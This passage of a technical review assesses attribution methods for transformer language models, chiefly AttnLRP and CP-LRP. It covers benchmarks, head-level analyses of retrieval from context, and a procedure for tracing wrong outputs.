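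On SQuAD v2, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages, AttnLRP's top-1 accuracy with Mixtral 8x7b was 0.96, against 0.50 for CP-LRP, meaning that AttnLRP's highest-scoring token was almost always in the answer. However, AtMan overlapped the answer better, at 0.83 against 0.72 for AttnLRP, which put more relevance on words outside the answer. That is a fault only if the model didn't use those words, which the overlap score doesn't measure.

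### Finding the subject of a verb

Subject-verb agreement allows a stricter test of the same kind, because the subject determines whether the verb is singular or plural. Arras and colleagues built a benchmark of 29,000 samples from natural sentences, using a parser to mark each verb's subject. Their target was the logit of the predicted verb form minus the logit of the other form, and they kept only the samples the model got right.

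The table gives the percentage of samples in which at least one of the two highest-scoring tokens belonged to the subject:

| Method | BERT base | GPT-2 small | GPT-2 XL | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP | 77.5 | 70.5 | 77.9 | 88.4 | 88.5 |
| CP-LRP | 68.8 | 73.8 | 82.3 | 69.0 | 74.7 |
| ALTI-Logit | not tested | 86.7 | 88.5 | 69.0 | 61.4 |
| Gradient times input | 29.2 | 26.2 | 32.1 | 36.5 | 37.7 |
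| Random scores | 8.0 | 27.7 | 27.7 | 24.1 | 24.1 |

AttnLRP leads clearly on both Llama models, but ALTI-Logit and CP-LRP beat it on both GPT-2 models. Arras and colleagues couldn't explain the difference. Llama's gated feed-forward layers, which GPT-2 lacks, may be part of the reason. But BERT lacks them too, and AttnLRP still beat CP-LRP there.

Gradient times input did little better than chance on the decoders and slightly worse than chance on GPT-2 small. Without the modified propagation rules, LRP reduces to gradient times input, so those rules account for most of LRP's accuracy on these models.

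Another measure in the benchmark shows how much a test can depend on its assumptions. It counts a token inside the subject as correct if its relevance is positive, and a token outside the subject as correct if its relevance is zero or negative. AttnLRP scored 0.38 on Llama-3.2-1B, below the 0.50 for random scores. Arras and colleagues concluded that the assumption about signs was wrong. This seems right, because words outside the subject can also support the correct verb form. Only 39 per cent of AttnLRP's positive relevance fell on the subject, even though its top-ranked tokens usually included the subject.

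Labelling errors can matter as much as the choice of method. An earlier benchmark, introduced with ALTI-Logit, marked the first subject in each sentence, even when the verb belonged to a different subject. On GPT-2 small, ALTI-Logit scored about 0.60 with those labels and 0.81 with corrected ones, on a measure based on the rank of the best-scoring subject token.

### Larger models, and AttnLRP under another name

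The sentences in that benchmark were short, and the largest model had three billion parameters. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (Jantsch, Koh and colleagues, 2026) tested models with up to 32 billion. Its method, LTP, carries the target token's unembedding vector backward through the network and multiplies the result by each token's embedding. The paper reports no LRP baseline.

But LTP's equations are very close to LRP's. By default, LTP sends half the signal through the values, a quarter through the queries and a quarter through the keys. It splits the signal equally between the two branches of a gated layer, holds the normalisation scale constant, and uses the softmax's ordinary gradient, which Jantsch and colleagues credit to Achtibat and colleagues. The modified-gradient version of AttnLRP uses exactly the same factors. Unless the code departs from the equations, default LTP is the same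 method as AttnLRP, and its results are the best evidence in this report on how AttnLRP performs on larger decoders.

Jantsch and colleagues replaced token embeddings with zeros and recorded the probability of the correct next token. They subtracted the area under the curve for removing the top-ranked tokens from the area for keeping only those tokens:

| Model and task | LTP | Best other method | Random |
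|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, factual prompts | 28.1 | 19.6 (last-layer attention) | 8.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, SQuAD v2 | 74.8 | 72.4 (mean attention) | 1.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, film reviews | 30.2 | 11.9 (last-layer attention) | 1.5 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct, factual prompts | 15.8 | 20.5 (DePass) | 8.1 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct, SQuAD v2 | 81.9 | 79.9 (mean attention) | 1.1 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, factual prompts | 31.0 | 21.6 (last-layer attention) | 9.8 |

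Jantsch and colleagues describe LTP as consistently the most faithful method, but it did worse than DePass on factual prompts with Qwen3-4B and worse than mean attention on film reviews with Llama 2. DePass splits each hidden state into parts and passes them forward through the network with the network's activations frozen.

Averaging the attention weights came within about two points of LTP on SQuAD, so a method can do well at finding a short answer in a passage without tracing much of the computation. Film reviews are harder because the evidence is spread over many words, and LTP had a large lead on them with Llama 3.1.

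#### What the weight sweep shows about CP-LRP

Jantsch and colleagues also varied the weights, and some of their settings match CP-LRP. Sending everything through the values and the ungated branch gives CP-LRP as Achtibat and colleagues extended it. Their sweep on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct therefore contains a comparison of the two variants, though the paper doesn't present it as one. The second column concerns the model's heads and neurons, on a task where the model has to supply the right name:

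| Weights | Tokens, film reviews | Heads and neurons, name task |
|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP (default) | 38.3 | 87.7 |
| All attention relevance to the values | 28.4 | 29.1 |
| All gated-layer relevance to the ungated branch | 26.2 | 45.0 |
| Both, as in CP-LRP | 27.4 | 30.0 |

AttnLRP's weights did much better on both tasks. Changing only the gated layers hurt the token scores as much as changing only the attention. This supports the idea that gating matters in the Llama results, and a comparison on BERT couldn't have shown it. (The default scores 38.3 here but 30.2 in the main results for film reviews, with no explanation, so these figures are useful mainly for comparison with one another.)

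Equal splitting isn't always best. For heads and neurons, sending 90 per cent of the gated layers' relevance through the gate raised the score from 87.7 to 153.4. Scores can exceed 100 because zeroing the remaining components also removes those that opposed the answer, which can make the model more confident than the intact model. So a high score doesn't necessarily mean that the chosen components reproduce the model's normal behaviour.

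### Testing scores for heads and neurons

Activation patching, a more careful test for internal components, overwrites one component's activation and measures the change in the output. On the name task, Jantsch and colleagues compared LTP with patching for all 1,024 attention heads of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using 200 prompts. The correlation was 0.80, and 14 of the top 20 heads were the same. The rank correlation over all heads was only 0.39. They attribute this to about 900 heads that have almost no effect, so their order is mostly noise. If LTP is AttnLRP, this is fairly good evidence that AttnLRP can find the most important heads in a large decoder.

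Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka Attribution*, included AttnLRP in a direct comparison. They used the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which covers 12 combinations of task and model, from GPT-2 small to Llama-3.1-8B. Each task has pairs of similar prompts with different answers. The test keeps the k highest-ranked components and gives all the others the activations they had on the second prompt. With D as the logit difference between the two answers, the score is

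F(k) = (D_k − D_0) / (D_all − D_0)

A score of 0 means the kept components restored none of the original preference, and 1 means they restored all of it. The benchmark then computes the area under F as k increases. Because the replacement activations come from a real prompt, this test avoids the empty inputs that zeroing creates.

Arora and colleagues' method, MAttr, learns a ranking of components by gradient descent, keeping a randomly chosen number of them at each step. It beat every baseline they tested, including AttnLRP, by a statistically significant margin. They still count AttnLRP among the strong baselines, and its rankings resembled MAttr's. The weaker gradient methods' rankings were similar to MAttr's for attention heads but differed for the feed-forward layers.

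MAttr leads partly because F has no upper limit, which rewards components that produce a larger preference than the intact model had. MAttr's components produce a much larger one, with an average F of 5.6 on the official leaderboard, against 1.95 for the next entry. Arora and colleagues point out this weakness and add a measure based on how often the right answer still wins. On that measure, integrated gradients came close to MAttr or beat it, depending on the kind of component. MAttr also learns one ranking for a whole task, so it can't replace a relevance map for a single answer.

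### The same function, different scores

Some faults can be found without running a model. For example, AttnLRP's product rule can give different explanations for two networks that compute the same function, so it lacks a property one might expect, called implementation invariance. You et al. show this with y = x₁x₂x₃ and inputs of 2, 3 and 4, which give an output of 24.

If the network multiplies x₁ by x₂ first, the last product is (x₁x₂) · x₃. The equal-split rule gives 12 to x₃ and 12 to the pair, and the pair then shares its 12 equally. If the network multiplies x₂ by x₃ first, x₁ receives the 12 instead:

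| Input | (x₁x₂)x₃ | x₁(x₂x₃) | Leave-one-out | Three-way split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ = 2 | 6 | 12 | 24 | 8 |
| x₂ = 3 | 6 | 6 | 24 | 8 |
| x₃ = 4 | 12 | 6 | 24 | 8 |
| Total | 24 | 24 | 72 | 24 |

Leave-one-out gives the same scores for both networks, because setting any input to zero makes the whole output zero. But its scores add up to three times the output, so it isn't conservative. Splitting the output among all three factors at once would be both invariant and conservative, but the software would have to detect that the two multiplications form a single product.

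You and colleagues also tested the effect on small attention networks without a softmax, trained to recognise handwritten digits. Without a softmax, the network can multiply queries, keys and values in either order. The versions using each order shared their weights and computed the same function, but the correlation between their AttnLRP maps was only 0.79. Both versions' maps had almost no correlation with leave-one-out scores (0.07 and −0.07). Integrated gradients gave identical maps for the two versions but had a correlation of −0.37 with leave-one-out, so invariance alone doesn't make scores agree with the effects of removing parts of the input.

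In an ordinary decoder, the softmax sits between the two multiplications and fixes their order, so this exact problem doesn't arise. It can arise in mixture-of-experts layers, which multiply a routing weight, a gate and an ungated branch. If the code applies the routing weight to the expert's finished output, the router receives half the relevance and the two branches a quarter each. If it applies the routing weight to the ungated branch before the gating, the gate receives half and the other two a quarter each. The model's predictions are the same either way, so anyone comparing router relevance across implementations should check the order first.

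### Does CP-LRP agree better with leave-one-out?

The case for CP-LRP rests mainly on You and colleagues' tests with BERT. They fine-tuned nothing themselves but used existing classifiers for short film-review sentences (SST) and full reviews (IMDB). They hid one token at a time with the attention mask, recorded the change in the predicted class's logit, and compared these changes with the relevance scores:

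| Data and method | Correlation with leave-one-out | Gap between removal curves |
|---|---|---|
| SST, AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.83 |
| SST, CP-LRP | 0.52 | 0.79 |
| SST, leave-one-out | 1 | 0.78 |
| IMDB, AttnLRP | 0.25 | 6.36 |
| IMDB, CP-LRP | 0.26 | 6.75 |
| IMDB, leave-one-out | 1 | 3.14 |

CP-LRP agrees much better with leave-one-out on SST, but the difference almost disappears on IMDB. You et al. suggest that this is because words in longer texts are more correlated. If a review repeats its opinion, leave-one-out scores become small and noisy.

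The last column gives a reason not to treat leave-one-out as the correct answer. On IMDB, both LRP variants ranked tokens far better than leave-one-out, even though their correlation with it was only about 0.25. The IMDB removal curves took away 16 tokens at a time, while leave-one-out removed one, so it could miss words that mattered only together. On SST, the three methods had similar gaps. AttnLRP was better at finding words whose removal destroyed the prediction, and CP-LRP was better at finding words the model didn't need.

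You and colleagues also applied CP-LRP's treatment of attention to some layers and AttnLRP's to the rest. On SST, using CP-LRP's treatment in only the last six of BERT's 12 layers raised the correlation to 0.55, slightly higher than using it in every layer. The IMDB results only partly support your conclusion that AttnLRP's softmax rule does the most harm in the middle and later layers. The correlation rose from 0.25 to 0.30 with CP-LRP's treatment in the first seven layers, but fell to 0.20 with it in only the last two.

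The way You et al. normalized the maps may also have affected AttnLRP's results. They divided each map by its total before computing the correlation. This makes no difference if the total is positive, but it reverses the sign of every score if the total is negative. AttnLRP doesn't conserve relevance, so its total can be negative even when the logit is positive.

The BERT results may not carry over to large decoders, because BERT classifiers read text in both directions, choose between two classes and have no gated layers. On Llama models, AttnLRP did better in the 2024 removal test, in the grammar benchmark and, if LTP's equations are a fair guide, in the 2026 weight sweep. None of these studies measured how well both variants agree with leave-one-out on a large decoder. For Llama-like models, the evidence favours AttnLRP for ranking tokens, but the BERT results are a good reason to be careful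 about the size and sign of its individual scores.

### Checking one's own model

Since results vary so much between models and tasks, it makes sense to check LRP on the model and prompts in question. The following procedure takes a few thousand forward passes for each method:

1. Collect about 100 prompts of the kind that need explaining, and fix the targets before looking at any maps. Set half the prompts aside.
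2. Check the modified model's logits as described earlier. AttnLRP's scores may be far from adding up to the logit: with LTP, the average discrepancy on factual prompts was about 0.73 on a normalised scale.
3. Compute AttnLRP and CP-LRP maps, along with random scores, mean attention and gradient times input. Mean attention is the baseline to beat, given how well it did on SQuAD.
4. Remove tokens in 20 steps, from most to least relevant and in reverse. For 100 prompts, this takes 4,000 forward passes per method. In long contexts, remove whole sentences so that the remaining text stays readable.
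5. Repeat the test with a different kind of removal, such as masking instead of zeroing. If the best method changes, the difference between the methods is too small to rely on.
6. For prompts with a known source, replace the answer in the passage with a plausible alternative. If the model's answer doesn't change, it probably didn't depend on that passage, and the prompt is unsuitable for an overlap test.
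7. Remove sentences one at a time on a smaller set of prompts and compare the effects with the summed relevance, including the signs. Where they disagree, look for a second sentence with the same information and remove both.
8. Choose the variant on the first half of the prompts and report its results on the second half. Compare methods prompt by prompt, since a few prompts with very large logits can dominate an average.

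If LRP doesn't beat mean attention on the held-out prompts, its token maps add little for that task. It may still be useful for heads and neurons, but those scores need to be tested separately by patching a sample of components. The checks need to be repeated after a change of model or prompt format, or a switch to quantised weights.

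## What relevance shows about retrieval from the context

A model that answers a question about a passage can copy the answer from the passage or supply it from knowledge stored in its weights. The answer alone often doesn't show which happened, because both sources usually give the same answer. Relevance scores for attention heads can help separate the two cases.

In *The Atlas of In-Context Learning*, Kahardipraja, Achtibat and colleagues (2025) used AttnLRP to look for two kinds of attention heads in three instruction-tuned models: Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, with 1,024 heads each, and Gemma-2-9B, with 672. *In-context heads* contribute mainly when the answer comes from the prompt, and *parametric heads* contribute mainly when it comes from the weights.

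### Scoring heads with and without a passage

Each head produces an output vector at every position. Kahardipraja and colleagues compute the relevance of every number in these vectors for the logit of the answer, set the negative values to zero, and add up the rest over all positions i and dimensions k:

R_h = Σᵢ Σₖ max(0, R(zᵢₖ))

With the modified gradient, R(zᵢₖ) is simply zᵢₖ times its gradient.

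Kahardipraja and colleagues then compare each head's score in two settings. In the *open-book* setting, the prompt contains a question and a passage in which a false answer replaces the true one. For example, the passage might state that Mike Tyson was a firefighter, and the question might ask what he has worked as. If the model answers "firefighter", it almost certainly took the answer from the passage, since it would have learned "boxer" from its training data. In the *closed-book* setting, the prompt contains only the question, and the analysis includes only questions that the model answers correctly from memory.

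A head's final score is the difference between its two averages:

D_h = mean R_h(false answer, open-book) − mean R_h(true answer, closed-book)

The 100 attention heads with the highest D scores count as in-context heads, and the 100 with the lowest count as parametric heads. The questions come from NQ-Swap, a set of 4,746 Google search queries with Wikipedia passages. Computing the scores took about eight hours.

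In all three models, the in-context heads cluster in the middle layers, and the parametric heads are in the early and late layers. Attention-based work partly supports this pattern. *AttnComp* (2025) found that certain middle-layer heads in Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2-7B attend noticeably more to the relevant evidence in an article.

### Removing the heads

To test whether these heads matter, Kahardipraja and colleagues set their activations to zero and measured recall, which is how much of the reference answer appears in the response. For Llama 3.1, zeroing 20 heads reduced recall by 13.86 to 63.84 per cent, depending on the setting, and zeroing 100 reduced it by 44.26 to 68.66 per cent. The researchers don't specify whether these are relative reductions or percentage points. Zeroing randomly chosen heads had hardly any effect, so the reductions depend on which heads are zeroed.

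The reductions also held on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions that was not used to choose the heads. This makes it less likely that the method merely picked up quirks of NQ-Swap.

The two groups are not fully independent. Removing parametric heads had little effect when the model had a passage, and it slightly improved recall of the false answers, presumably because the model's own knowledge interfered less with its use of the text. But removing in-context heads also reduced recall when there was no passage. Some of these heads must therefore do something other than retrieve text, and Kahardipraja and colleagues suggest that they process the question.

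They also compared their heads with heads chosen by attention weight. Removing 20 in-context heads did about as much damage as removing 100 of the attention-based ones. This is good evidence that relevance finds heads that matter for the answer, but it doesn't show that relevance is five times better at finding heads that copy. The attention-based method selects only for copying, while the in-context group also includes heads that process the question. A model that misinterprets the question will answer badly even if it can copy well.

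### Task heads and retrieval heads

To separate these functions, Kahardipraja and colleagues look at where each head's relevance falls in the prompt. AttnLRP assigns relevance to every attention weight aᵢⱼ, which links an attending position i to a source position j. Adding the positive relevance over all attending positions gives one score for each source token:

ρⱼ = Σᵢ max(0, R(aᵢⱼ))

A head's task score is the sum of ρⱼ over the question tokens, and its retrieval score is the sum over the answer tokens in the passage. Heads with the highest task scores are called *task heads*, and those with the highest retrieval scores are called *retrieval heads*. The same head can score high on both.

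If a head's source scores are 3 on the question, 1 on the answer and 2 on the rest of the passage, its task score is 3 and its retrieval score is 1. The 2 on the rest of the passage counts towards neither score, although those words may have helped the model find the answer.

CP-LRP can't provide this split because it assigns no relevance to attention weights. In Llama 3.1, task relevance peaks in the middle layers and retrieval relevance in later ones, which suggests that the model interprets the question before it extracts the answer. Most task and retrieval heads are also among the strongest in-context heads, but some task heads in Mistral and Gemma have negative D values, which puts them on the parametric side.

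### Transplanting tasks and facts

Removing a head shows that the model depends on it, but not what it contributes. Kahardipraja and colleagues therefore tried to transplant that contribution using *function vectors*, which in their experiments are the outputs of individual heads at the last token of a prompt.

To test task heads, the researchers gave the models a biography followed by a question such as "At which date was he born?" and saved the outputs of 40 heads. They then gave the models another person's biography without a question and inserted the saved outputs, multiplied by two or three. The models usually responded as if asked the original question, with an average recall of 88 to 95 per cent.

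For parametric heads, they saved vectors from the beginning of a statement about one person and inserted them into a question about another. When they inserted vectors from "John Backus was born in" into a question about Helena Bonham Carter's occupation, Llama answered with Backus's occupation, "computer scientist". The statement was about his birthplace, so the heads seem to have carried broader information about him than the next word required.

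For retrieval heads, they edited attention instead. They placed the title of a famous poem at a random point in a biography, asked no question, and forced the heads to attend to the title. The models then copied the title.

The table gives the gain in recall, in percentage points, over doing the same with random heads:

| Intervention | Llama 3.1 | Mistral | Gemma 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task vectors | 76.8 | 79.0 | 80.5 |
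| Parametric vectors | 32.2 | 31.1 | 28.0 |
| Attention edits on retrieval heads | 77.5 | 88.5 | 83.5 |

The gains show that the choice of heads matters a lot, but the interventions were strong. The attention edit added 5 to the scores of the title's tokens before the softmax and then multiplied them by 1,000. Gains under such an edit show that the heads *can* copy whatever they attend to, but they are weaker evidence of how much the heads copy in an ordinary run, where attention is less concentrated.

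The gains for parametric heads may be smaller partly because the feed-forward layers also store facts. Kahardipraja and colleagues leave these layers out and acknowledge this as a limitation. The feed-forward layers also matter for answers taken from a passage. *Attributing Response to Context* (2025) removed the most relevant sentence from the context and compared each component's output with and without that sentence. In Qwen2-1.5B, the middle and higher feed-forward layers contributed significantly, as did attention heads in the higher layers.

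### Tracing an answer to its source

Once relevance has identified the retrieval heads, a method that needs much less compute can use them to trace new answers to their source. Kahardipraja and colleagues trained a linear probe, a weighted sum, to predict whether an answer token came from the passage or from the model's memory. The probe uses 40 retrieval heads in Llama and Mistral and 30 in Gemma.

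The probe measures how strongly each head's output promotes the answer token. It normalises the output and takes its dot product with the token's unembedding vector, a technique known as the *logit lens*. The probe's score is Σ_h w_h L_h, where L_h is this measure for head h and w_h is the head's learned weight. A high score suggests that the answer came from the passage.

The same numbers can locate the source token. Each head's attention from the final position to position j, written a_hj, is weighted by the head's contribution to the probe:

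score of position j = Σ_h w_h · L_h · a_hj

The position with the highest score is the predicted source. A plain average of the heads' attention maps did about 10 per cent worse, so knowing which heads promote the answer helps locate the source.

| Measure | Llama 3.1 | Mistral | Gemma 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passage or memory (ROC AUC) | 95% | 98% | 94% |
| Source token found, probe and attention | 97% | 96% | 84% |
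| Source token found, AttnLRP | 98% | 99% | 96% |

The ROC AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen passage token gets a higher probe score than a randomly chosen memory token, so random guessing would give 50 per cent. AttnLRP located the source more accurately than the probe in all three models, by a wide margin in Gemma, but it needs a backward pass for each answer. The probe needs only values from the forward pass, so it suits applications that must trace many answers quickly.

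A plain text search for the answer token might separate the two groups in this test almost as well as the probe does, because the passages contain the false answer and, in most cases, probably not the true one. Users will find it difficult to tell where an answer came from when it appears in the passage and the model also knows it. NQ-Swap excludes this case by design because it uses false answers.

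*Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* (2026) studied this case with a different probe, which attributed 87.1 per cent of answers to the passage when the passage and the model's memory could each supply the answer. When the passage was irrelevant to a fact the model knew, the probe attributed 92 per cent of answers to memory, so it wasn't just detecting the presence of a passage. The 87.1 per cent is still the probe's estimate, because there is no independent label for which source the model used when both agree.

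Forty heads may also be more than the task requires. *On Mechanistic Circuits for Extractive Question-Answering* (2025) found a few heads that attend mainly to the answer in the passage. Using just one of these heads to locate the source outperformed several attribution baselines on questions whose answers are spans of text.

### What the head score can hide

Dropping negative relevance makes the two groups easier to separate, according to Kahardipraja and colleagues, but it also hides heads that contribute negatively to the answer. If one head has relevances of 5 and −5 at two positions and another has 3 and 0, the first gets a score of 5 and outranks the second, even though the first has no net contribution.

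Some heads do seem to harm retrieval. *SEAL* (2025) removed one head at a time from LongChat-7B, a long-context model, and tested how well it found numbers in a text. Removing certain heads raised or lowered accuracy by about 20 per cent or more. A score built only from positive relevance can't identify the harmful heads. Reporting the positive and negative sums separately would keep that information and add almost no computation.

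The difference D has a further problem, because it measures how much a head's relevance changes but not how specialised the head is:

| Head | Open-book score | Closed-book score | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 8 | 2 |
| B | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| C | 1 | 4 | −3 |

Heads A and B have the same D, although A is active in both settings and B only when there is a passage. Open-book prompts are also longer, so the sum over positions has more terms, which may raise the open-book scores of heads that are active everywhere. A simple way to check whether prompt length affects the ranking would be to divide each head's score by the total for all heads in the same prompt.

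The fixed number of 100 heads is also a convenience. It covers about 10 per cent of the heads in Llama and Mistral but 15 per cent in Gemma, and the removal results suggest that the right number varies by setting. In the setting where removing 20 heads of Llama did the most damage, removing another 80 could have added at most 4.8 to the reduction (68.66 minus 63.84). Where removing 20 heads did the least damage, removing another 80 added at least 30.4. One ability therefore depended on a small group of heads and another on many more.

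In the later experiments, when Kahardipraja and colleagues used only task heads that were also strong in-context heads, recall for birth dates in Gemma fell from 99 to 22 per cent. This strict cut-off evidently excluded weaker heads that mattered for that question. A plot of recall against the number of heads removed is more informative than a list of 100 heads.

### Retrieval heads found from attention

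Before relevance was used this way, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, found retrieval heads using attention alone. They used a *needle-in-a-haystack* test, hiding a short fact (the needle) in a long, unrelated text and asking the model for it.

A head counts as copying a token if it attends most strongly to a token in the needle and the model generates that same token. The head's retrieval score is the fraction of the needle's tokens it copies. Wu and colleagues averaged this score over about 600 tests per model and called a head a retrieval head if the average was above 0.1.

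Only about 3 to 6 per cent of heads qualified as retrieval heads, in models from four families. Masking the top 50 retrieval heads reduced performance on the needle test to below 50 per cent in every model, while masking random heads did much less harm. Fine-tuned models mostly kept the retrieval heads of their base model, and the heads' scores in the base and fine-tuned models had correlations above 0.8.

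Wu and colleagues' method is simple and needs no backward pass, but it finds only heads that copy text literally. A head that reads the question, or one that gathers evidence for an answer in different words, gets a score of zero. The method also ignores the size of the value vectors. Newer variants relax the copying requirement. *DySCO* (2026), for instance, uses heads chosen by how much attention they direct from the question to relevant parts of the context in realistic tasks. This criterion can include heads that don't copy, but it still relies on attention weights.

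### Heads that change from token to token

The relevance score and Wu and colleagues' score are both averages over many prompts. In *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) instead examined which heads copy at each step of generation. They used Wu and colleagues' copying test with random strings of characters, which no model could have memorised.

In Llama-3.1-8B, an average of 13 heads copied at each step, but 238 heads did so at least once. The set of copying heads also changed quickly, with an average Jaccard index of 0.28 between one step and the next (the number of heads in both sets divided by the number in either).

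Lin and colleagues argue that even a long fixed list misses most of the heads that matter. They point out that the Jaccard index with the fixed list falls from 0.35 for the top 20 heads to 0.12 for the top 100. But the index falls mostly because the list gets longer. Even if a list of 100 heads included all 13 active heads, the index would be only 13/100, or 0.13, because the other 87 would be inactive.

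The reported values give a lower bound on how many active heads the list contains. The two sets together always include at least 100 heads, so the number in both must be at least 100 times the index:

| Model | Active heads per step | Index with top 100 | Share of active heads in top 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.97 | 0.1236 | at least 95% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 9.69 | 0.0964 | at least 99% |
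| Qwen3-8B | 20.18 | 0.1799 | at least 89% |
| Llama-2-13B | 6.20 | 0.0612 | at least 98% |
| Phi-4-mini | 6.13 | 0.0606 | at least 98% |

Assuming both averages cover the same steps, a fixed list of 100 heads contains nearly all the heads that copy at any given moment. A list of 20 contains only about two thirds of them in Llama-3.1-8B. So the model uses a different handful of heads for each token but draws almost all of them from a stable pool. 100 seems a reasonable size for that pool, though far fewer heads copy at any one token. Kahardipraja and colleagues' 100 in-context heads are a different group, so the result may not apply to them.

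The masking tests do show that the active heads matter at each step. Masking the heads that were copying at that moment did far more damage than masking the same average number from the fixed list. In another test on Llama-3.1-8B, other heads began to copy when Lin and colleagues masked the active ones, including up to seven of the top 20. Even so, accuracy fell from 100 per cent to zero once they had masked 20 heads. (The test is strict, since one wrong character in the string counts as a complete failure.)

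The practical benefit of choosing heads at each step is less clear. Lin and colleagues used five heads to select the parts of a text that a model could see while answering HotpotQA questions. Llama-3.1-8B answered 45.6 per cent of questions exactly with heads chosen at each step, against 39.8 per cent with a fixed set. With ten heads, the advantage almost disappeared, at 28.6 against 28.0 per cent. Llama-3.2-3B did better with the fixed set, at 42.8 against 38.4 per cent.

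LRP is well suited to the same question because it can take each answer token as a separate target and score every head's contribution to it. This would also identify heads that contribute without copying, and the answers in these tests are short enough to keep the amount of computation manageable.

### How deep in the model the passage matters

Relevance can also indicate in which layers the model uses each part of a prompt. Gao, Lin and colleagues (2025) used AttnLRP in *Understanding LLMs' Cross-Lingual Context Retrieval* to study questions in one language about a passage in another. They define a token's *major relevance depth* as the first layer by which its hidden states have accumulated 95 per cent of their total relevance across all layers.

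Suppose a token's hidden states in five successive layers have relevance shares of 0.50, 0.25, 0.15, 0.07 and 0.03. The running total is 0.90 after three layers and 0.97 after four, so the depth is 4. After that layer, the token's position contributes little, usually because attention has already moved the token's information to other positions.

For Llama-3.1-8B, the depth was about 0.4 of the way through the model for the question and about 0.7 for the passage, or roughly layers 12 and 22 of the 31 that Gao and colleagues count. The order was the same in all 12 languages they tested and in the other Llama models, although the pattern was weaker in Llama 2. They conclude that the model encodes the question and then retrieves the answer.

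Part of the difference may arise because the depth of the question or passage is taken as the greatest depth of any of its tokens. A passage has many more tokens than a question, so it is more likely to contain one with an unusually large depth. Comparing the median token depth in each part, or sampling equal numbers of tokens from both, would remove this bias.

In the same study, Gao and colleagues also found support for the two phases by comparing the model's hidden states for the same question in English and in other languages. The states for the passage changed course at a relative depth of about 0.4 and were most similar at about 0.7. At the last prompt token, which predicts the start of the answer, similarity levelled off around the middle of the model. These measurements don't use relevance, so the bias described above can't explain them.

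The order also matches Kahardipraja and colleagues' finding that task relevance peaks before retrieval relevance. It suggests checking the middle layers when a wrong answer seems to come from misinterpreting the question, and later layers when the model interpreted the question correctly but retrieved the wrong text. The boundaries are averages, though, and the 95 per cent threshold allows some relevance to remain in later layers.

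### Learning from examples

Retrieving a fact from the prompt differs from learning a task from examples in the prompt, although researchers use the term *in-context learning* for both. A prompt might give three English words with their French translations and then a fourth English word. The model has to infer that it should translate the fourth word, and it can't copy the answer from the prompt.

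Relevance studies have shown much less about how models learn from examples in the prompt. Kahardipraja and colleagues deliberately restrict their work to retrieval, and they derive their task vectors from written questions, not examples. Gao and colleagues included two worked examples in most of their prompts, but their main findings concern the question and the passage, not what the model learned from the examples.

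Other methods give clearer evidence. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) removed two kinds of attention heads from 12 models and compared the effects. *Induction heads* find an earlier occurrence of a pattern and copy what followed it, while *function-vector heads* carry a compact encoding of the task. Learning from a few examples depended mainly on the function-vector heads, especially in larger models. A list of retrieval heads would therefore be a poor guide to how a model learns from examples.

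*Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning via Attention Head Analysis* divides in-context learning further. It uses a form of logit attribution, rather than LRP, to identify some heads that recognise which task the examples show and others that learn how inputs relate to outputs. Experiments that removed heads and altered the inputs supported this division.

Kahardipraja and colleagues' contrast could be adapted to this question by computing each head's relevance once with correct examples and once with their answers shuffled. Heads whose relevance changed most would be candidates for learning the relation between input and output, and removing them would test whether the model needs them.

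### Longer contexts

Attention has been studied on much longer prompts than those in the relevance experiments on heads. Wu and colleagues tested contexts from 1,000 to 50,000 tokens. Kahardipraja and colleagues used single retrieved documents or short passages, and Gao and colleagues used paragraphs from XQuAD, a multilingual set of reading comprehension questions. The 2024 benchmark by Achtibat and colleagues went up to 4,096 tokens but measured time and memory, not whether the relevance was accurate.

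Results on short passages may not hold for long ones. A long document contains more text that resembles the answer, and small amounts of relevance on thousands of irrelevant tokens can add up. In Pan and colleagues' experiment, described earlier, AttnLRP became worse at finding key tokens as the model's reasoning grew longer. That experiment concerned long outputs, however, so the same decline may not occur with a long document and a short answer.

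Memory limits the task and retrieval scores because they need the relevance of individual attention weights, which fused attention doesn't provide. For a 50,000-token prompt in Llama-3.1-8B, storing the weights of a single layer would take 160 GB, so code would have to compute them in blocks and add up the relevance as it goes. The basic head score needs much less memory because it uses only the heads' outputs, which take about 0.4 GB per layer at the same length.

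A direct test would place the short counterfactual passages at different points in increasing amounts of unrelated text. If the same heads kept the highest scores and removing them still stopped the model from giving the false answer, the findings would extend to long contexts. Since the sum over positions grows with prompt length, the comparison should use each head's share of the total relevance.

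## Using relevance to trace and correct wrong outputs

When a model gives a wrong answer, a relevance map can show which words in the context favoured the mistake. But an answer may run to hundreds of tokens, and most of them may be fine, so someone first has to find where it went wrong. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, from April 2026, presents a procedure for this kind of debugging and tests it on failures from four standard benchmarks.

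### From a wrong answer to a relevance map

The procedure has five steps:

1. Let the model answer with greedy decoding, so that the failure is reproducible.
2. Find the first token at which the answer leaves a correct course. Four large language models each propose a token, and human annotators check the cases where at least two agree.
3. Find a replacement that puts the answer back on course. The researchers take the highest-ranked suitable token among the model's top ten. If there is none, they look at the top ten of a larger model from the same family, and as a last resort they choose a token by hand.
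4. Run AttnLRP on the logit of the wrong token minus the logit of the replacement, so that positive relevance favours the error and negative relevance the replacement.
5. If the map doesn't explain the choice, build an attribution graph, which shows how relevance passes between hidden states at different layers and positions.

The second step is somewhat imprecise. On three of the benchmarks, at least two of the four models named the same token in 56 to 74 per cent of cases. This rises to 87 to 89 per cent if tokens up to three positions apart count as a match, a margin the human check also allowed. But a map explains only one prediction, so a map for a token three positions away explains a different prediction.

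The choice of replacement seems to matter less. The researchers tried three other replacements for each of 12 failures, and an average of about 7.5 of the ten tokens that most favoured the error stayed the same.

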